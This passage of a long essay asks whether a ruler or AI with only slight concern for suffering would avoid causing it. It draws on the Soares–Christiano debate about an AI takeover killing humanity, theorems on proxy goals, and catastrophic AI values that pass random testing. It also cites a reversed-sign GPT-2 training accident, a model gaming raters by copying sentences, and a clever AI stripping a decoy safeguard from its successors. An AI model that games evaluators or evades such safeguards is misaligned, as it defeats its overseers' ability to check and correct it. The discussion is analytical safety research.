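| How performance is spread | 10¹² designs, 1% painless | 10¹² designs, half painless | 10¹⁰⁰ designs, 1% painless |
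|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to a ceiling | 1 part in 10¹⁰ | 1 part in 10¹² | 1 part in 10⁹⁸ |
| Exponential tail | 17% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Pareto tail, exponent 2 | 90% | 29% | 90% |

With a Pareto tail, having more designs to choose from doesn't help, because the best painful and painless designs improve at the same rate and the ratio between them stays the same. With an exponential tail, the loss from excluding painful designs shrinks, but slowly. To reduce it to one in a million, the engineers would need about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ designs. That many are possible, since a design that involves 6.6 million yes-or-no choices has about that many variants. But no one could test them one by one, so the engineers would need a more efficient way to find the best.

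Physics limits many kinds of performance. For example, a given amount of energy can produce only so much beef. This supports Habryka, because it makes the tails without a ceiling less realistic, but a ceiling alone doesn't ensure that avoiding suffering sacrifices little performance. Suppose a design has ten parts, each of which falls short of perfection by a random amount between 0 and 100%, and the whole works only as well as its worst part. Very few designs come close to the ceiling, because all ten parts have to be good at once. The best of 10¹² designs typically reaches about 94% of the ceiling and the best of 10¹⁰ about 90%, so if avoiding suffering narrows the choice from 10¹² to 10¹⁰, it lowers performance by roughly 4%. A ruler with linear values who gives suffering a weight of only 0.00001 would refuse to give up that much.

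Nobody knows which of these pictures best describes the design of minds. The assumption that suffering is random may matter more than the shape of the tail. If suffering requires machinery that does nothing useful, the best design is probably painless, in which case *c* is zero. If suffering helps a mind learn, few of the best designs will be painless, and *c* will be larger than in the table.

### Soares and Christiano on a trillionth of kindness

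In 2023 Nate Soares and Paul Christiano had a similar argument about whether a tiny amount of caring would be enough to stop an AI that had seized power from killing everyone. They were discussing extinction rather than suffering. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Christiano helped develop the training of AI on human feedback.

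In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill humanity. It could use the living things on Earth as fuel. Even if it ignored them, they would freeze once it enclosed the Sun to collect all the sunlight. It might also kill humans to stop them from building a rival. Soares considers the objection that people still keep horses even though cars have replaced them, and answers that those horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI that liked humans in the same way wouldn't kill us, but Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

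Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should use numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. Keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion by more like a month than a year. He argued that because the gain is so small, "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would matter more.

Christiano then pointed out that a trillionth is very little, about $100 a year for all of humanity. He thought most human societies would spend much more than that on many odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods who almost certainly don't exist. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight each other for resources, a weak AI might have to kill people to win, and an AI might have some other preference that conflicted with our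 survival.

They continued the argument under another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak beings want. He measured it by the share of resources someone would devote to it, and thought humanity's share was well over a millionth. Humans are our only example of intelligent minds, so he didn't see how Soares could be so confident that an AI's share would be less than a trillionth. He argued that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind, and that kindness on this scale takes so few resources that evolution or training would hardly select against it.

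Soares doubted that humans are kind in this sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on fish who also grow wiser and learn about friendship. A small preference may go unsatisfied, he argued, even when it would take few resources to satisfy, because the agent may prefer a slightly different outcome. He also thought that most of the many ways to care about what weak beings want would turn out badly for us. For instance, an AI might grant everybody's wishes and let most people ruin themselves.

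Christiano wasn't convinced that this describes ordinary people. He argued that most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures hated it. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep humans alive and change them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky later supported Soares's side with an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He calculates that an AI would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by letting sunlight reach the Earth, and compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no. In the model, a tiny *c* does not help when *w* is zero. Rich people give away a much larger share of their money than this, but they choose the causes. Agreeing to about 2.2 billion requests for $77 would use up Arnault's fortune.

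*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, comes closer to Christiano's view. It estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. It puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motivation would not be enough at about 20%. Together these give a roughly 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

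The notes list several ways in which a small motivation could fail. An AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss, or it might be racing against other AIs. It might also never get round to sparing anyone. People and organisations are bad at handling very small, easy priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. This is a weakness of the model above, in which the ruler always acts on even the smallest difference in value. Habryka's ruler could hand the job to his AI, but he would have to remember to ask, or the AI would have to know him well enough to do it unprompted.

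### From sparing humanity to preventing suffering

Christiano's case is in some ways stronger when the agent is a human ruler, because Soares mainly doubted that AIs would end up with anything like human kindness, and Habryka's ruler starts out human. If Christiano is right that humanity as a whole would spend more than a millionth of its resources on weak beings, then probably few individual people have no concern for them at all.

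A concern for suffering may also be easier to satisfy than Christiano's kindness. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of their own money to end it, but wouldn't have minded a future with no chickens. The commenter meant this as evidence that humans are less kind than Christiano thinks, and it is, as far as the survival of chickens is concerned. But a ruler with the same attitude would never create a suffering chicken, and could avoid doing so without working out what chickens want.

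Humanity lives on one planet, so sparing it takes a smaller and smaller share of an AI's resources as the AI acquires more stars. But if a ruler's most efficient workers suffer, they suffer wherever he employs them, and the resources needed to replace them grow as fast as his economy. Suppose he is willing to spend a billionth of his resources on preventing suffering, which would have been enough to save everyone on Earth. If switching entirely to painless workers would use 1% of his output, he could replace one worker in ten million. Around a star with 10²⁵ such workers, he would spare 10¹⁸ of them, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, but leave 99.99999% of the suffering in place.

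This calculation assumes that the ruler sets aside a fixed share of his resources, which is how Christiano measures kindness. A linear ruler with a tiny concern for suffering instead spends nothing when *ws* is below *c*, and whatever it takes to replace every worker when *ws* is above *c*.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes suggested some numbers that could support Habryka's view. An AI that loses 1 point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use as it likes would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. The reader thought it very unlikely that an AI would have such values, but a human ruler might have something like them. If he also lost a point for every mind that suffered, he would gladly accept a loss of 1%, or even 99%, to avoid having 10²⁵ suffering workers at a star. A small concern for each victim may therefore be more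 than enough, provided the total concern keeps growing with the number of victims. If it stopped growing at a million victims, preventing their suffering would be worth only 1,000 stars to him.

Christiano also limited kindness to beings who already exist, and the ruler's workers don't exist until he creates them. Habryka argued against Christiano in the same discussion. He didn't expect such kindness to survive "cosmic levels of optimization pressure", and thought that after reflection even he would probably stop giving special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive at the time. This doesn't contradict his 2026 essay, because he was talking about respect for what existing beings want, and a dislike of suffering could well be more durable. But he gives no reason in the essay to think it is.

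Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about AI in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could act that way for many different reasons. Similarly, a single weight can't describe a ruler who hates to see people in pain but never thinks about the pain of software. His *w* would be high for some workers and zero for others.

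Finally, a tiny preference can also favour suffering. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of some nastier human preference, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies. Christiano answered that he had deliberately set spite aside and was only disputing the claim that an AI wouldn't care either way. That was fair in a debate about indifference, but a ruler may well have both motives. If he likes suffering with weight *v*, he chooses the painless method only when (*w* − *v*)*s* is greater than *c*. With *s* = 1, *w* = 0.00001 and *v* = 0.00002, he would switch to the painless method only if it produced over one part in 100,000 more than the painful one.

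## What happens when concern is left out or given the wrong weight

The arithmetic above took the ruler's goal as given. He wanted some good, disliked suffering to a certain degree, and got whatever outcome scored best. But a goal can be faulty. It may leave out suffering, either because the ruler doesn't care about it or because the AI carrying out his wishes has an incomplete description of them. It may also give suffering too little weight or misdescribe it. Several researchers have proved general results about faulty goals, which apply here if we treat freedom from suffering as one valued feature among many, like beauty or friendship.

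### Fragile values and dull futures

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He describes a mind that has nearly all our values but lacks boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the right feelings but not the events that normally cause them, so it would keep feeling that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A third, whose goals left out conscious experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every omission.

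Habryka starts from much the same idea as Yudkowsky, that values depend on many separate features, but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. Their views are easier to reconcile than they look, because Yudkowsky expects ruined futures to be dull and pointless, "tiled with paperclips", rather than painful.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He thinks this worry applies much less to people who mainly want something not to exist. Someone whose main concern is suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. Freedom from suffering is unusual because optimising for a goal that ignores suffering completely can still produce a future without it.

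Leaving out concern for suffering is much more dangerous when the goal is otherwise close to human values. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to create people, but a ruler who wants cities, armies and admirers will create a great many. If his goal doesn't include concern for suffering, nothing in it protects them.

### How hard the ruler pushes

Carlsmith also asks how extreme the optimisation has to be before small differences in values matter. Even a half-hearted paperclip maximiser would make little that humans care about, but its goal has almost nothing in common with ours. Two people who disagree about whether to maximise total or average happiness would support many of the same policies today, and their plans would diverge only if they could search a much larger range of possible worlds. He doubts that every capable agent would search that hard or want that much. An agent might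 get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%.

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants that very hard optimisation for slightly wrong long-term values would produce a roughly valueless world, except when those values put "non-trivial weight" on something exactly right. Habryka's claim requires much less weight than that, but the weight only has to avoid one bad thing rather than create a good world.

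Gentler optimisation would make mistakes in the goal less dangerous, but it would also weaken Habryka's argument. A ruler who made moderate improvements to farming might end up with better barns and healthier cows. He would need a more thorough search to discover that he doesn't need cows at all, and that kind of search would also find the most extreme way to satisfy a badly described goal.

### What happens to a feature the goal doesn't mention

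*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants a robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what they value. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the person cares about, and more of any feature is better. The robot pursues a proxy, a stand-in goal that depends on only some of the features. A cost function *C* gives each state a number, and resources allow only states with *C* ≤ 0. Each feature has a lowest possible level.

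They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one weren't, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. Its score would go up, so it wouldn't yet have reached the best state by its own goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. If it maximises the sum of those two, each rises to about 7.1 while diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a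 total of about 14.1. They find that the true total rises at first and then falls as the system optimises, and that optimising for any other pair eventually does harm too.

A feature at its minimum isn't always a disaster, so they also ask when optimisation is certain to do unlimited damage. The condition is that, for every level of overall value *u*, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least *u* is compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, you can't let one feature get worse without limit and keep making up for it with more of the others.

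If the condition holds for every *u*, then pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually brings overall value down to *u* or below, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. This happens because, among the states worth at least *u*, one scores highest by the proxy. The robot can beat that score by sacrificing a little more of the unmentioned feature, so it ends up in a state worth less than *u*. The converse also holds. Without the condition, some incomplete proxy can be pursued without this guaranteed loss.

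### Whether reducing suffering always uses resources

If the missing feature is freedom from suffering, its lowest possible level is the greatest amount of suffering that could exist. Taken literally, then, the theorem implies that a ruler whose goal didn't mention suffering would cause as much of it as physics allows.

This alarming conclusion depends on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that providing more of any valued feature always uses resources, so a robot can always gain something by providing less of it. The assumption is plausible for beauty or for the diversity of a website's content, but it is often false for freedom from suffering, because tormented minds need energy and computers. A ruler who wanted only beef would save both by not creating such minds.

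An example with invented numbers shows what can happen without the assumption. Suppose a factory's output is 100 − (*x* − *m*)², where *x* is the amount its workers suffer and *m* is the amount at which they are most productive. An owner who ignores suffering will choose *x* = *m*. If suffering serves no purpose, *m* is 0 and his workers don't suffer. If some distress makes them learn faster, *m* might be 3. He will then choose 3 rather than the greatest possible amount, because workers in constant agony would produce less.

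A tiny concern for suffering would lead him to choose slightly less than 3, but not to give up 9% of output to remove all the suffering.

Readers of *On the fragility of values*, a forum post about the same problem, had a similar disagreement. One pointed out that nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a lot of it. Another replied that industry mass-produces only a few of the molecules possible in nature, so most things that nobody is aiming for don't get made. Suffering could be like carbon dioxide, a by-product of something useful, or like a molecule that no factory makes. The theorem can't show which, because the answer is built into its cost function.

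### When leaving something out makes the world worse

The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about unmentioned features but thinks compactness is the wrong test for whether optimisation does harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only combinations with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. True value is *x* + *y*, so the best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64.

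Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, and somebody maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to 0, which still uses 1 of the 20 units because 2⁰ = 1. The other 19 units allow happiness to rise from 3 to about 4.25, but true value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, optimisation raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, but optimisation does harm in only one. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to explain when proxies make things worse. The condition guarantees a loss only if the unmentioned feature can fall far enough, and here beauty can't fall below zero.

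He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He converts the total *x* + *y* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)). This doesn't change which states are better than others, so maximising happiness is as bad an idea as before. But every state is now worth more than 0. Because the condition ignores the lower limits on happiness and beauty, the set of states worth at least 0 and within the cost limit is unbounded, so it isn't compact.

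Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy leaves out. Maximising a proxy that drives all the omitted features to their minimum will then miss the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds when the present world has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every possible state with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy will then eventually make the world worse than it is now.

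In the example, Actual Balance holds when the starting point is (3, 3) but not when it is (2, 2). Neth measures the damage by comparing the final state reached by optimising the proxy with the best possible state and with the starting point. The final state falls short of the best state by about 2.4 in both cases. It is about 1.75 worse than the starting point at (3, 3) and about 0.25 better than the one at (2, 2).

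Neth's point about lower limits is less comforting when the missing feature is freedom from suffering. A world can't have less than no beauty, but it could have vastly more suffering than ours. Almost everyone would agree that any world with the most suffering possible would be worse than the present one, so Actual Balance seems to hold. This isn't enough to rescue the alarming conclusion, because Neth's conditions show only that driving a feature to its minimum would be bad. He still relies on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to show that optimising a proxy would drive it there.

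Neth also stresses that these results describe where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. A proxy can do good for a long time first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can, at least in theory, avoid the loss by changing the proxy at regular intervals as the world changes. A ruler who had forgotten to mention suffering could similarly look at the workers his AI had created and correct its instructions, but a ruler who didn't care about suffering would have no reason to.

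### Goals that are right almost everywhere

A goal can also fail because it scores a few states wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine that researchers test an AI's values against human values and release it only if the two are similar enough. The AI then optimises the world with increasing power, so the probability of reaching a state it values highly approaches 1. They call the AI's values catastrophic if this always reduces expected human value to the lowest possible level.

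In one of their examples, an AI controls two switches on a railway. If both trains go straight on, the result is worth 0.9 to the humans. If only one train turns, it is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the train. If both turn, they crash, and the result is worth 0. The AI agrees about the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1. It is wrong about only one state in four, but it will choose that one. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, and an error about a single one could be just as bad.

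Stricter tests don't solve the problem when the world can vary continuously. Suppose the AI passes if its score for a randomly chosen state is very likely to be within a small margin of ours. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can always pass, however small we make the margin and the chance of exceeding it. Roughly, they start with human values, find the state that humans consider worst, and add a thin spike there so that the AI scores that state highest. If the spike is thin enough, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

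They say they have proved only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and that the values they construct aren't "particularly natural". Humans might well consider a universe of agony the worst possible state, but the same construction would work with a spike above almost any other state. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a mistake to lead to agony rather than to something dull.

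An error that is small everywhere does much less harm. Let *U* be the correct goal, and suppose an AI maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is an error that always lies between 0 and 1. As *On the fragility of values* points out, the outcome can fall short of the best by at most 1 unit of *U*, because the error can't make up for a larger loss. If the best possible world is worth a million units, losing one matters little.

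The post contrasts this with leaving something out. In its example, there are a hundred valued things, including friendship, love and autonomy, and a world is only as good as whichever of these it has least of. If the goal omits autonomy, the AI may never raise it above zero, and the whole world is then worth zero. Omitting even one item in a hundred can therefore be an enormous mistake in exactly the worlds that the faulty goal ranks highest. Similarly, a goal that ignores suffering may match ours for nearly every society that has existed, yet differ badly from it for an economy of 10²⁵ frightened workers.

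Cross and colleagues suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from among the best options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a quantiliser chooses from the top 1% of options, and a spike covers one option in a billion. The quantiliser would choose the spike with a probability of at most one in ten million, whereas a perfect optimiser would always choose it.

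A quantiliser protects well against rare, freakish outcomes, but not against ordinary ones. If half of the best 1% of farms kept animals in pain, a quantiliser choosing at random from that 1% would pick one of those farms half the time. To prevent this, the goal has to include avoiding the animals' pain.

### When the weights are wrong

A goal can include everything that matters but with the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues consider an AI that cares about all the same features as humans and always prefers more of each, but trades them off differently. For example, humans might value two features *a* and *b* as 2*a* + *b*, while the AI values them as *a* + 2*b*.

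An AI like this will always end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can improve one valued feature without worsening another, but it could end up anywhere on that frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that if the range of possible outcomes is bounded, some goal of this kind brings human value to or below a given level exactly when the frontier contains a point that bad. The worst outcome that wrong weights can produce is therefore the point on the frontier that humans like least.

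Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. It can buy expensive ingredients and serve a few good meals, or buy cheap ones and serve many bad meals. The owners hope for a compromise. But the frontier includes a point where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices customer satisfaction completely. An AI that cares about satisfaction could still choose that point if it would make customers happier only when this didn't mean serving fewer meals.

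The same reasoning applies to suffering. Suppose a ruler can choose among four futures:

| Future | Goods | Suffering | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | No |
| B | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| C | 99 | 10 | Yes |
| D | 90 | 0 | Yes |

A ruler with no concern for suffering might choose either A or B. If he has any concern at all, he'll choose B over A, because he gets the same goods with less suffering, but nothing more is guaranteed. If he gives suffering very little weight, he will stay at B, because even moving to C would sacrifice one unit of goods.

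Suppose somebody else judges the outcome and minds a unit of suffering as much as losing a unit of goods. To this person, B is worth 40, C is worth 89 and D is worth 90. The ruler's tiny concern has prevented A, which is worth 0, but still leads to B, the worst point on the frontier. In general, a positive weight on suffering guarantees only the removal of suffering that can be removed without giving up any goods.

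That can still be a useful guarantee, because a ruler with even the slightest concern will avoid causing suffering through carelessness if being careful takes no effort. But Habryka's conclusion also requires the frontier to include a future with almost as many goods as B and hardly any suffering.

The frontier also rules out the worst future. Suppose a ruler values goods and dislikes suffering, however slightly. A universe with no goods and as much suffering as possible can't be on his frontier, because nearly any other universe is better in at least one respect and no worse in the other. Wrong weights alone would never lead him there. Cross and colleagues similarly find that total catastrophe in their model requires an outcome that is neither better nor worse than any other in every respect, and they describe possible worlds with this shape as unnatural.

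### Reversed signs

All these results assume that the AI's goal is to increase what humans consider good. People who study suffering risks also worry about near misses, in which an AI's goal is almost right but the remaining error makes the outcome much worse than an unrelated goal would. The simplest case is a reversed sign, which turns "as little suffering as possible" into "as much as possible".

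This happened on a small scale at OpenAI. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to continue text in ways that people liked. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards low ratings. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed a penalty that keeps a model's writing close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

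The accident shows that a sign error can make a system pursue the opposite of its goal while leaving it competent. It doesn't show how often this would happen in a more powerful system. Engineers can check for sign errors, and if someone monitored the tests, an AI that did the opposite of everything it was asked would be easy to spot.

The harm also depends on which part of the goal is reversed. Suppose a ruling AI's goal is to maximise goods − *w* × suffering, with a tiny *w*. If an error reverses only the sign of the suffering term, the AI maximises goods + *w* × suffering. It still gives goods far more weight, so it adds suffering only where this means giving up almost no goods. In the table above, it would choose A instead of B.

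If the error reverses the whole goal, the AI maximises *w* × suffering − goods. It does this by making no goods and using its resources to cause suffering, however small *w* is. Even a concern too weak to spare a single worker under the intended goal could therefore fill the universe with suffering. If *w* were exactly zero, the reversed goal would lead to an empty universe instead.

| What the goal says about suffering | Goal carried out correctly | Only the part about suffering reversed | Whole goal reversed |
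|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As much suffering as is useful | No change | No goods, and no reason to cause suffering |
| Tiny weight against it | Avoids suffering that is nearly free to avoid | Adds suffering that is nearly free to add | As much suffering as possible |
| Large weight against it | Little or no suffering | Sacrifices many goods to cause suffering | As much suffering as possible |

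Mentioning suffering in a goal can therefore be risky. Suppose a goal that ignored suffering would lead to a ten-thousandth of the greatest amount possible. Adding concern could prevent at most that ten-thousandth, while reversing the whole goal would produce nearly the full amount. If the chance of a reversal were greater than about one in ten thousand, adding concern would increase expected suffering. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, and the calculation ignores everything except suffering, but it shows why even a very unlikely accidental reversal could matter.

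On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers guarding against the sign errors described earlier by giving an AI a decoy. The AI's goal would treat some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If a fault reversed the goal, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string. He thinks this would fail, because a clever AI would notice that nobody would bother to cause the event unless the AI's goal singled it out. It would then have a reason to remove the decoy from any successor it built.

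He prefers not to describe the worst outcomes to an early AI at all. The people who label its training examples could use a single label, "bad", for death and for anything worse than death. The AI would learn to avoid both, but it would lack the information to work out which was worse. He also suggests that the AI should avoid large effects that its operators haven't approved.

This might work for an AI with a limited task, but Habryka's ruler wants an AI that understands his values well enough to redesign the world. If he cares only a little about suffering, his AI has to know how much suffering matters to him compared with everything else, which is the information Yudkowsky wants to withhold. Habryka can fairly reply that he assumes a faithful AI, so a reversed goal is outside his argument. The possibility of a reversed goal would still matter to anyone who relied on the argument when deciding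 whether to build such an AI.

### Wrong ideas of suffering

An AI could also try to promote happiness but misunderstand what it is. A ruler might ask for a universe of happy people and get people who smile and call themselves happy but are anxious most of the time. They would probably suffer much less than victims of a reversed goal, because nothing would be selecting for pain. But there might be very many of them, since the AI would believe it was doing exactly what he wanted.

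OpenAI's experiment included a milder error of this kind. The researchers also trained the model to summarise articles, and asked people to compare its summaries. They told the raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but said nothing against copying. The model learned to copy whole sentences. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by humans. The raters strongly preferred a copy of an article's first three sentences to the human summaries, but the researchers disagreed. Copying made it easy for the model to be accurate and for hurried raters to check that it was.

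Screams and grimaces are easy to check too. If people taught an AI about suffering mostly by labelling those, it might learn to produce workers who never scream. If the workers still suffered, that would be very bad, and hard to correct because the ruler would see nothing wrong.

It isn't clear that near misses would cause more suffering overall than goals unrelated to human values. A paperclip maximiser might run the painful simulations described earlier, while an AI with a slightly wrong idea of human values might refuse to torture anyone. But the near-miss AI would also want to create many more minds.

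Carlsmith suggests a way to make goals less sensitive to such errors, although he is writing about AI that follows instructions, not about suffering. He contrasts recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. He thinks an AI can do the first reliably even with a slightly strange idea of what a cat is, because it isn't pushing that idea to an extreme. He would like AI systems to treat honesty similarly, as a test an action must pass before they consider its other merits.

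A ruler could do the same with suffering, by having his AI reject every plan that involves it and choose freely among the rest. Unlike a tiny weight, this rule would still exclude suffering when it became useful. But he would have to care enough to accept the rule even if it meant choosing future D over future B. His AI would also still search for the most productive plan the rule allowed. If suffering increased productivity, the search would favour plans in which the AI had failed to recognise it. Carlsmith acknowledges the general problem, that an AI with a goal and a prohibition may look for the nearest strategy that the prohibition doesn't cover.

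## Whose suffering people care about

A ruler's concern can have gaps like those in an AI's instructions. He may hate to see a dog in pain but never think about fish. He may care about anything that feels, but believe his software feels nothing. Or he may care about everyone who suffers, but be hardly more troubled by a trillion victims than by a thousand. In each case, his concern would be real but would not protect the beings who need it.

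Habryka doubts that a ruler would create many beings he didn't care about, but farming suggests that a ruler might. People breed tens of billions of animals every year for meat, eggs and milk, and most of these people give the animals very little thought.

### What people say about farmed animals and what they buy

According to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, humans slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, and including fish more than doubles the total. Our World in Data also cites the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to new groups. The institute estimates that factory farms hold 74% of land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any given time, but warns that this figure is very uncertain.

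The number of animals raised for meat has grown partly because people eat more chicken. The average person ate 2.86 kg of it in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022, according to Sentient Media. A chicken provides far less meat than a pig or a cow, so it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat.

In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey of American adults, about 70% said they were somewhat uncomfortable with how the food industry uses animals, and 49% supported a ban on factory farming. But 75% said they usually bought products from animals that had been treated humanely. This can't be true of most of what they ate, since the institute estimates that about 99% of American farmed animals live in factory farms. And 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though nearly all Americans eat meat, so many of them seem not to have thought about what their answers would require.

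Votes are better evidence, because they can change the law. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which sets minimum space requirements for laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and bans the sale of products from animals kept in less space. The pork industry has fought the law ever since. A federal court dismissed most of the claims in a challenge by Triumph Foods but let part of the case continue (Neeley, 2026, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*). In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a more ambitious proposal to end factory farming within 25 years.

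The vote-buy gap is economists' term for the difference between how people vote on animal welfare and what they buy. One explanation is that a shopper who pays extra for higher-welfare eggs changes almost nothing, while a law changes how every farmer in the market behaves. Habryka's ruler is more like a voter than a shopper, because his decision would settle how everyone treats animals. The Californian result is therefore mildly encouraging for Habryka. The Swiss result suggests that support falls when the changes are large, although Switzerland already had stricter welfare laws than most countries, and its voters may have seen less need for new ones.

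West interprets what people buy more optimistically in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*. He points out that some people are vegan and that more people pay extra for animal products they believe are less inhumane. He knows of no large group that goes out of its way to make farmed animals suffer more. He reasons that if people dislike cruelty even slightly, they will choose the humane product once it is cheaper, and perhaps even when it costs slightly more.

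Factory farming seems to be an example of this. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* attributes it to "a combination of expedience and indifference" rather than malice. One of West's commenters thought "greedy" was a better word than "lazy", since rebuilding chicken housing to give each bird less space took work. But greed would also lead farmers to give up the birds if they could make more money without them.

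### The bans on cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, is the closest thing so far to Habryka's pile of muscle and fat cells. Winston Churchill predicted it in 1931 (Flynn 2026, *Sunday Edition*). Investors put more than $2.5 billion into cultivated meat and seafood from 2021 to 2023. Bruce Friedrich, a long-time advocate of the technology, shared a cultivated chicken nugget with a friend in 2016 and guesses that it cost about $15,000 (*Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, 2026). By March 2025, a restaurant in Washington could serve more than 60 people a five-course dinner built around cultivated meatballs and salmon.

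West foresaw in 2017 that people might oppose the technology out of a misguided appeal to nature, as some oppose genetically modified crops. American regulators first approved cultivated chicken for sale in 2023, and Florida and Alabama banned it the next year. Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas followed, though Indiana's and Texas's bans last only two years. Mississippi's legislators voted unanimously for penalties of up to $500 and three months in jail, according to Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*.

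In 2026 South Dakota became the eighth state to ban cell-cultured meat. CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed a ban lasting from July 2026 to June 2031, but vetoed a bill that would have classified the product as adulterated food. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend Florida's ban while the producer Upside Foods challenges it. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that the company can still argue that the ban unlawfully restricts trade between states.

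Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023. Hungary's parliament did the same in November 2025, by 140 votes to 10 with 18 abstentions (Racz, 2025, *Hungary bans cell-based meat*).

The bans' supporters didn't say they wanted animals to suffer. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Florida Bans “Cultivated” Meat*, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he was protecting people from a "global elite" that wanted to force them to eat cultivated meat, and his press release mentioned protecting farmers. Supporters in Hungary and Italy appealed to national culture. The Institute for Justice (2025), which represents Upside Foods in court, says agricultural interests lobbied for the American bans.

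Most of the public may disagree with them. Food Business MEA's *Hungary bans cultivated meat amid EU pushback* cites surveys in which over 60% of Europeans, and around 55% of Hungarians, supported allowing cultivated meat to be sold if it met safety standards.

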